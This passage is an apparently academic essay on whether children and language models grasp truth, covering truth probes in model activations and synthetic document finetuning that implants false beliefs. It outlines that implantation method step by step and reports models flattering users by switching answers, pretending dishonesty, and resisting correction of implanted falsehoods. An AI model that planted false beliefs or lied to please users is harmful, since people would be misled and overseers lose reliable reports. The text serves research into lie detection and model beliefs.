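Rejecting a falsehood looks more like using the concept of truth, at least when a child draws a conclusion from the rejection. The three-year-olds who went from "it's not true that the coin is in the white box" to looking in the other box made an inference that the equivalence schema supports. Horwich and the inferentialists should count this as some evidence that the children have the concept, although both require more than one kind of inference.

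Slightly older children can follow a longer chain of claims about who is mistaken. Mascaro and Morin told four- and five-year-olds that a frog believed a coin was in the red box, that an elephant thought the frog was wrong, and that the elephant was wrong. The four-year-olds correctly chose the red box 73 per cent of the time, and the five-year-olds 96 per cent. To reach this answer by reasoning, a child has to see that the frog's belief is true if it is false that the belief is false.

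The standard task tests the most demanding ability, which is thinking of a belief as false. Having this ability is good evidence that a child has the concept of truth. But requiring it for the concept would exclude three-year-olds who can already use "it's not true" to find a coin. If Davidson required it, he would also have to deny that these children have beliefs.

If the false-belief proposal is right, the child with the crayon box lacks the concept of truth, yet she corrected her belief as soon as she saw the sweets. In that case, people can correct their beliefs about ordinary things without the concept, and an adult who fails to correct his may have some other problem. If the proposal is wrong, the child's failure on the task is no reason to deny that she has the concept.

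Mascaro and Morin describe experiments in which three-year-olds kept following an informant's advice about where something was, even though he misled them up to ten times in a row. Koenig and Paul Harris, whose work Pasquini (2007) discusses, found that three-year-olds were worse than four-year-olds at choosing between an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one, but not at choosing between an accurate speaker and an ignorant one. Koenig and Harris suggested that the younger children don't fully understand that a speaker can have false beliefs.

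Mascaro and Morin think that the children are too trusting. Young children know little and depend on a few adults for nearly everything, so they have good reason to believe what people tell them. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither implies that the children can't think of a statement as false. Most three-year-olds stopped following the puppet once the experimenter told them that what it said wasn't true. A child who follows a liar ten times may understand what it is to say something false and still expect the liar to be right the next time.

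## Language models whose activations separate true from false statements

Psychologists infer what a three-year-old understands from her words and actions, but researchers studying a language model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement. In many models, true and false statements produce systematically different activations, and a simple classifier can tell them apart. Such a model seems to register the difference between truth and falsity, even if much of what it writes is false. To decide whether it has the concept of truth, we need to know what the difference in its activations tracks and how the model uses it.

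### From a sentence to a truth direction

A language model predicts how a text will continue. After "New Orleans is in", it should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the steps in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's list takes in information only from earlier tokens, then goes through a calculation of its own. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list in the final layer.

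Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each one produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for the full stop at the end of "The city of Paris is in France." Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token, here the full stop, is the natural place to look for anything the model has computed about the whole sentence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from such a list whether the sentence was true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one for each layer. For the simplest task they had 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and they used 1,116 for training and the rest for testing. If h is the list for one statement and μ is the average list for the training statements, the probe calculates:

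p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the lists had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (0.8, 0.2), the sum would be 1.4 and the probe's output about 0.80. Training adjusts the weights until statements labelled true get high outputs and statements labelled false get low ones. The weights then define a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

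Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

An accurate probe doesn't necessarily reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. If she predicts the opposite of whatever he says, her forecasts will be accurate and depend entirely on his advice, but they won't be his beliefs. Likewise, a probe learns to use the activations in whatever way best fits the labels people gave it.

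### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions. The probes did well when tested on subjects left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, and their probes got 83 per cent of scientific facts right in the last layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Probes whose training included the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies still got only 53 to 60 per cent right.

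The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to a classifier of cows and camels that may mistake a cow on a beach for a camel because, in its training photographs, every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that doesn't use labels at all. It works on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the affirmative and negated statements, training tries to make the following sum small, on average over all the pairs:

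(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a total loss of 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80 per cent, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. But a probe can also get a tiny loss by giving 0.99 to "The earth is flat" and 0.01 to its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts, the loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving affirmative statements 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01.

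They also argue that consistency can never be enough to identify truth. The probabilities that a statement is true and widely believed, and that it is false or not widely believed, also add up to 1, so a probe that tracked *true and widely believed* could be perfectly consistent.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a better case for a truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used a simpler probe, which subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They also altered activations along the resulting direction to see how this affected the model's judgements of whether statements were true. They concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of such statements along a line. But statements such as "Paris is in France" sometimes seemed to have a different truth direction from their negations.

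### Two directions instead of one

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in 2024 by proposing two directions. One is a general truth direction. The other, the polarity direction, separates true from false in affirmative statements and does the reverse in negated ones. With made-up values of +1 and −1, the account looks like this:

| Statement | True? | Polarity direction | General truth direction |
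|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | +1 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either direction, because the two always agree on those statements. If it weights them equally, its totals for the four statements are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so it can't tell the true negated statement from the false one. If it gives the polarity direction more weight, it labels the true negated statement false and the false one true. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found this reversal in a small model. A direction derived from affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on negated facts.

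In the table, the polarity direction is positive exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". This helps determine whether the statement is true, but it is not the same as truth.

Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the general direction and the polarity direction depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements, but on negated ones they almost always scored false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). In layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, the general direction was the stronger of the two, and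 probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

So the model seems to compute early on whether Paris and France belong together, and to incorporate "not" later. If that is right, the probes failed on negated sentences partly because of the layers researchers chose. The choice of layers doesn't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used some of the last layers of their model.

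### When truth takes several steps to work out

Probes do worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on simple city statements worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on these lists. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five.

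The result was similar for arithmetic. In one of the later layers, a probe trained on single operations such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. But it did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three.

A person who can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in her head has no opinion on whether the answer is 13. That doesn't show that she lacks the concept of truth, and a probe's failure to detect a judgment in a model that hasn't finished the calculation doesn't show that the model lacks it either. The results for lists of five cities are harder to explain this way. A probe trained on those lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether the statements were true, but much of it wasn't along the direction that worked for lists of two.

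The truth direction also depends on whether the model is asked to judge the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The question also made truth directions more alike across subjects, and a probe trained on single operations then ranked the simple city statements perfectly. This difference isn't surprising, since people can also read a sentence without considering whether it is true.

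Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models may keep track of more steps. The harder statements were also longer, and their length could account for some of the change.

### Lies, flattery and made-up cities

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether models have one truth direction or many. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that they have both. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

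To test for flattering lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For the other kind of lie, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They then counted a true statement as a lie because it wasn't what the user had asked for.

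A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every kind. The authors conclude that general truth directions exist, and that a probe trained on one subject can miss them because it also picks up directions that work only for that subject. When they removed the general directions from the activations, they found other directions that separated true from false statements on one subject but performed close to chance on the rest.

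In the dishonesty test, the labels reversed ordinary truth, so a probe that still tracked ordinary truth should have scored near 0. The actual score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction to pretend blurred the separation between true and false statements. The probe's failure on the flattery test is harder to interpret, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its answer for a good reason. If it did, labelling the new answer a lie is a mistake, and a probe result that conflicts with that label may be correct.

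Most probes also classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have too little information to judge a statement either way. They tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their probe, which examines every token instead of just the last, found a separate signal for the third kind. They also found that the activations don't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites. Common probes failed to find a reliable direction that carried over to other statements, and were sometimes less accurate than just asking the model.

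The third signal might mean that the model is undecided, or only that the names are unfamiliar. If the model is undecided, the signal is some evidence that its activations distinguish *false* from *not something I believe*. A statement about an invented city would be something the model doesn't believe, but it needn't be false. The same difference came up with A, who could stay undecided about the number of stars and so show that she didn't mean "what I believe" by "true".

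### Whether activations contain more than the answer shows

A model that gave a wrong answer while its activations marked the right one as true would resemble a person who knows the right answer but says something else. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects of this kind. The researchers used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then chose whichever answer to a new question lay furthest along that direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract popular but false answers, this method raised one model's accuracy to 80 per cent, compared with 29 per cent when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

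The method's success depended on the form of the answers, however. When a model wrote five answers to each trivia question and the researchers used the direction to choose among them, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent. Choosing perfectly would have raised it to 46.7 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the fall to the mismatch between the model's own answers, which varied in length, and the short ones they had used to find the direction.

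Other studies from late 2026 are also discouraging. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that when models generate answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matches or outperforms probes of the activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from the question alone. Without such comparisons, a probe may seem to uncover hidden knowledge when it has only learned which questions are easy or what correct answers tend to look like.

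*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also describes an exception, a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up. The claim itself contained no clue to the answer. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure taken from the model's output scored 0.59. On long paths, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The model seems to have partly worked out where the ant ended up on short paths, without its output fully reflecting the result.

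A model may also have trouble with the answer words. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested models that had to answer "No" when something was correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.479, about as well as guessing, but 0.754 when it had to answer "0". A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.802 with "No" and 0.838 with "0". The two-year-olds who followed a puppet after hearing that what it said was "not true" may likewise have had trouble with that phrase.

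### How a truth direction can arise in training

In its basic training, a language model only learns to predict text, without being told which sentences are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that tracking truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They found some evidence of this clustering in news articles. About 2 per cent of the events that annotators could classify with certainty had not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

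They then built a very small model and trained it on sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a share ρ of the sequences, both capitals were right. In the rest, both were random. With ρ = 0.8 and 20 possible capitals, a model that ignores the first capital should always give the right second one a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. A model that checks the first capital can be almost certain when it is right, and spread its bets when it is wrong. When there are very many possible capitals, the saving in prediction error is:

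H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 0.72 bits when ρ = 0.8, and it is largest when right and random sequences are equally common.

The small model makes the check by cancellation. In a simplified form:

1. "France" contributes *Paris* minus *France* to the activations.
2. "Paris" contributes *France* minus *Paris*, so the two contributions cancel.
3. If the text says "Rome" instead, that word contributes *Italy* minus *Rome*, and nothing cancels.
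4. The model then rescales each list of activations to a standard length. Any other information in the list becomes relatively stronger after a cancellation, so the next prediction is more confident. The rescaling also makes true and false sequences separable by a linear probe.

In a trained version with 512 subjects, the model memorised the right pairs within about 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Larger models trained on ordinary sentences went through the same two stages. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which was not built for these experiments. It gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Pushing its activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability that the false sentences had lowered.

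Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "truth" in their small model just means the pairing that is frequent in training. If most training sequences had paired France with Lyon, the same mechanism would have produced a direction that marked Lyon as correct.

### Truth or something close to it

A truth direction might track another concept that coincides with truth on the statements researchers used. Researchers need statements with clear, undisputed labels, so almost every statement they label true is also widely accepted and easy to look up. To tell which concept the direction tracks, we need to test it on statements where the two differ.

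| Rival | A case where it differs from truth | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Words that belong together | "Paris is not in Australia" | Probes from early layers follow the rival, but probes from middle layers follow truth |
| What most texts state | A falsehood that most texts repeat | In the small model, the frequent pairing counts as true |
| What fits the conversation | A model pretending to be dishonest | Probes trained on ordinary statements do little better than guessing |
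| What is right or acceptable | "I told the jury the correct information" | Probes trained on facts also work on ethical statements |

Two results count against the simplest version of the likelihood reading, that probes only track how probable a sentence is. Probes from the middle layers correctly rank true but improbable sentences such as "Paris is not in Australia", which hardly anyone writes. Few texts contain "83 × 47 = 3,901" either, so a model that separates such equations from wrong ones has presumably done some calculation.

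It is harder to rule out that the activations track consensus rather than truth. Text is nearly all the evidence these models have, so when most texts repeat a falsehood, a model that believes it may be trusting its sources, as Ines trusted her almanac. We need a case where the model has other reasons to think the texts are wrong. TruthfulQA comes close, because its wrong answers are often popular ones. Armstrong and colleagues could pick out the true answers with a direction fitted to that test, but a direction fitted to science questions helped much less. We would expect this if the science direction partly tracked what people commonly say, but simple text features have succeeded elsewhere, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

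*Not One Belief* (2026) found that in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading changed with the answer that the model kept. This could mean that the direction tracks what fits the conversation. It could equally mean that the model revised a belief, since a person who changes her mind during an argument also changes what she takes to be true.

The ethical statements are the strangest case, because the sentence about the jury counts as "true" for describing acceptable behaviour, and we can't know whether anyone told the jury anything. If the same direction marks both this sentence and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", it may track something broader than truth, such as being right in some way. English speakers use "right" for both correct answers and good conduct without confusing them. The model may also be able to tell them apart, since Ying and colleagues found directions that work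 for some subjects and not others.

Kripke's sceptic could always invent another rival that fits every result. The rivals in the table deserve more attention than his because there are ordinary reasons to expect them and researchers can test them.

### Four requirements for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a pattern in a model's activations should meet before we treat it as a belief. A pattern can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

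**Accuracy** means that the pattern marks most statements correctly on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. They connect this with Davidson's principle of charity, which also starts with obvious matters and leaves room for error elsewhere. Truth directions do well on simple facts and worse where the model knows less, as we would expect if they reflect what it has learned. Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.938 on well-known facts, but 0.792 on a set that included many obscure ones. The model could correctly complete only about a third of a sample from that set.

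**Coherence** means that the pattern classifies related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change the classification. The early probes failed this test badly. Directions from middle layers pass it for statements containing "not" and "and", at least when the statements are short and about cities.

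**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the pattern works across subjects. The evidence for it is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA were almost at right angles in most of the models they tested, and concluded that models have several separate notions of a correct answer. But angles can mislead when activations have thousands of dimensions and hardly vary along most of them. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the dimensions along which activations do vary, the angle between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's subject, much better than the ordinary angle did.

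**Use** means that the model relies on the pattern the way a believer relies on beliefs. Researchers test this by pushing activations along a direction and observing the effect. Ying and colleagues tried this on a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while pushing along the general truth direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that a probe may be able to detect a general direction that plays no causal part in the model's answers. If they are right, the evidence for use is weakest for the general direction, which is the best candidate for a representation of truth as such.

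In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report that in three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness was never the direction that most effectively changed it. They show mathematically that this can happen even when there is only one underlying difference between true and false, because the best detector tilts away from that difference to avoid irrelevant variation. A model may therefore still use the difference a probe detects, even if pushing along the probe's direction has little effect.

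On balance, truth directions in these models look somewhat like beliefs about simple facts. There is strong evidence that the directions accurately separate true statements from false ones, but the evidence that the models use them is the weakest.

### Whether sorting is enough

A probe can sort true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, but that doesn't give the model the concept of truth. The probe does the sorting, and people have specified what it should detect. Similarly, a vet can reliably tell from a blood sample whether a dog has eaten chocolate, but the difference in the dog's blood doesn't give the dog the concept of chocolate.

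A model has a stronger claim to the concept of truth if it sorts true from false itself. The small model of Ravfogel and colleagues uses the difference between right and wrong pairs to set its confidence in the next one. But this is close to what vervet monkeys do when they stop responding to a monkey that has misled them. After a wrong pair, the small model relies less on what it has memorised, but it never draws a conclusion from the pair being wrong, whereas the three-year-olds concluded from "it's not true that the coin is in the white box" that it was in the other box.

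On Asay's account, a model has the concept of truth if and only if it can think anything true or false, so whether it has a truth direction doesn't matter. Truth directions matter to him only as evidence that the model has beliefs. Horwich would want the model to move between a claim and the claim that it is true, on any subject, because it is generally ready to accept the equivalence schema. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities isn't evidence of that readiness, because a model could mark "Paris is in France" as true without applying a concept of truth to the proposition. Davidson would also want a sign that the model understands that it could be wrong.

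A truth direction would still help us describe a model's mistakes. Suppose that a model marks "Bissau is in Congo" in the same way as the many true statements it gets right, repeats the claim when asked, and draws conclusions from it. It would be natural to say that the model has a false belief about Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this statement to show why the usual way of training probes makes such beliefs hard to find. The statement is labelled false, so a probe that correctly reported that the model treats it as true would be penalized. If a probe classified the statement as false while the model treated it as true in everything it wrote, we would have more reason to doubt the probe than to conclude that the model knew the statement was false.

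## Language models trained to believe falsehoods

Researchers can try to create false beliefs in a language model as well as look for them. They have trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents until it gave 450°F as the right temperature for baking a cake, which is a hundred degrees too hot. Because they choose the falsehood and still have the original model, they can check whether the trained one separates true from false on other subjects as well as it did before, a comparison nobody can make for a patient whose delusion began years ago.

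### Whether a language model can believe anything

If language models have no beliefs, this training can't give them false ones. In 2024 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan gave reasons to doubt that they have any. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda will probably answer "Burundi", but Shanahan argued that it only predicts which words are likely to follow the question, which isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Unlike people, a model that only predicts text can't check a sentence by looking, asking someone or arguing about it, so he concluded that it has no notion of truth or falsehood and no beliefs in the full sense. He expected the word "belief" to fit better once models had tools, cameras or robot bodies.

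On Shanahan's view, a model that keeps repeating a falsehood has neither beliefs nor the concept of truth, so it can't be misapplying that concept. Davidson also thought that nothing can have one without the other. But Shanahan was writing mainly about simple question-answering systems. Models now also work as coding agents, which write a program, run tests on it and change it when a test fails. This is at least similar to checking a claim against something outside the text.

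Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that what a model can represent can't be inferred from how it learned. A model may predict a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played well from an opening the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

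Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but they call the evidence about belief inconclusive. A belief should guide what a thinker does in many situations, but a model may behave very differently when someone slightly rewords a question. They consider this instability the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

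Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for instability directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they made 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision. For example, they could tell a model to order a kidney test whenever the chance of disease was above one in three, or tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as ordering a needless test. These instructions are equivalent because, if p is the chance of disease, the second favours testing when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

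Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers about a patient with a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient was ill. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent. Adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

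This is good evidence against the charge of instability, at least for capable models and yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence of belief, because one number could also explain most of what a spam filter does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a sceptical overview also from 2026, considers a theory on which a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a link between its internal states and the facts. The overview replies that the words could be about the world in this sense even if the model had no mental states. It finds "no strong evidence" that models have the kind of intentionality people sometimes attribute to them.

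The question is still open, although instability is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The experiments on implanted falsehoods mostly used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. If the tested models have beliefs at all, those beliefs may be less coherent than the ones Smolin and Wilder found in the most capable models.

### How to implant a falsehood

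The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it as follows:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. If cakes bake at 450°F, for instance, bakeries may need different safety rules.
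2. A language model planned many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then wrote them, criticised them and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the trained model tended to bring up the claim when nobody had asked about it.
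4. They trained a finished chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict this text, just as it had learned to predict text in its original training.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims in language models, usually one per model, and sorted the claims into four grades by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
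| Recent event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because the model's original training data ended earlier |
| Older event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

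Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under an inverse-cube law it would cut the force to an eighth. A model that accepted the inverse-cube law would have to reject or somehow explain a great deal of physics and astronomy.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model used the claim, whether it kept the claim under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. They compared synthetic document finetuning with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with editing the model's parameters directly.

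**Generality** is whether a model applies the false claim in related tasks that don't mention it. The researchers asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, all without mentioning the baking temperature. Models trained on the documents and models given the claim in their instructions usually answered as if cakes baked at 450°F. Direct changes to the parameters mostly failed to produce this effect. Some effects extended to distant topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

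The researchers also tested **robustness**, meaning whether a model kept the false claim under pressure. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Models trained on the documents usually kept the claim, and some tried to persuade their opponent, while models that had the claim only in their instructions often gave it up.

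Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and varied how long it reasoned. Longer reasoning also did almost nothing to correct the false beliefs. In one case, the model noted that the common advice was to bake cakes at 350°F, but still concluded that 450°F was best. A thinker whose only concept was "what most people say" would have no reason to reject what it took to be the common advice. The model may only have copied a familiar style of argument, but the passage is at least consistent with a thinker that has the concept of truth and a false belief about baking.

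The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a mental state is a belief only if the person who holds it is able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose parameters stay fixed after training. They reply that a model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation. A model that keeps a belief through four turns of argument can still meet Helton's condition, because she requires only the ability to change, and people also keep beliefs that they could give up.

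The model also has a reason to resist correction, because the researchers have just trained it on 40,000 documents supporting 450°F. Its position is similar to that of the man whose family has lied to him since birth, although its original training also included plenty of correct recipes. We don't need to suppose that it lacks the concept of truth to explain why it resists a few minutes of contradiction.

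Training models to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law worked much less well. One model used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly said the law was false. The model's beliefs about gravity may be fragmented, as David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were. Or the model may not believe the law at all and only follow the style of its training documents when a problem calls for a formula.

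To test **internal representation**, Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe on each edited model's activations for true and false general-knowledge statements, and checked that it also worked on other simple statements. They then applied the probe to the implanted claim and the truth it replaced, counting a success only if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the truth as false. Training on documents produced a high success rate for most claims, though a lower one for the egregious claims. So a probe that still sorted ordinary statements correctly classified "cakes bake at 450°F" as true and "cakes bake at 350°F" as false. We would expect this from a thinker who has the concept of truth but has misapplied it.

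The probe gave the same result for models that had the claim only in their instructions, which weakens the evidence. Those models often dropped the claim when challenged, so the probe may partly detect what is assumed in a conversation. This explanation is less plausible for the models trained on documents, because their instructions didn't mention the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from true statements. They fitted the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic, to avoid a probe that had just learned the answers. The probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about older events.

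A difference in activations doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. The probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations. Some implanted claims may therefore be more like things the model imagines than things it believes, which is roughly what Gregory Currie says about delusions.

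### What a damaged concept would look like

A high reading for an implanted claim is good evidence of belief only if the model still separates other truths from falsehoods. Suppose that true statements average 1 and false ones average 0, and that after training the claim about cakes reads 0.9. If other true and false statements still average 1 and 0, training has changed the model's belief about cakes. If they now average 0.9 and 0.8, the reading for cakes is weak evidence, because false statements on any subject read almost as high as true ones.

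We therefore need to know how well the model separates other true statements from false ones after the training. A researcher can measure this with the original model's truth direction or with a new one fitted to the trained model. If the original direction still works, the model separates them in much the same way as before. If only the new direction works, the model still separates them, but in a different way.

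### Four accounts of why people use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used the old direction. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents. Each set described a social world, and the worlds differed only in most people's main reason for using AI assistants: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just getting a task done. At most one of these accounts can be right, so at least three of the four sets taught something false.

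The documents came in groups of four that shared an outline, names and a task. In one group, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document, and only her purpose differs between the four versions. The researchers had every document state its account positively, partly because models can adopt a claim even from documents that mark it as false.

Each model endorsed the account in the documents it was trained on, and its estimates still favoured that account after it had read a message that its training had been false. Even when documents about exploitation made up only 1 per cent of the training text, models chose the exploitation account 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for models trained only on web pages.

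Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations and their negations. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models. Each model's own account scored as more true than the other three. When they negated the claims, the model's own account moved towards the false side and the others towards the true side. This happened in all 12 of the tests they could run. A direction that only detected familiar phrases wouldn't behave this way, since the negated claims contain nearly all the same words.

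The same direction still separated ordinary true and false statements. On 200 statements that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models. This is the clearest evidence of misapplication in these experiments, because the claims in the documents moved along this direction while other true and false statements stayed separated.

The 200 statements, however, covered the same subjects as those used to fit the direction, and training on documents about AI users is unlikely to change a model's beliefs about cities or Spanish. The trained models also scored lower than the original on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions have popular but false answers. They did worse on an instruction-following test too, so the style of training may partly explain the drop. The study does not show whether some falsehoods on other subjects became harder for the models to recognise.

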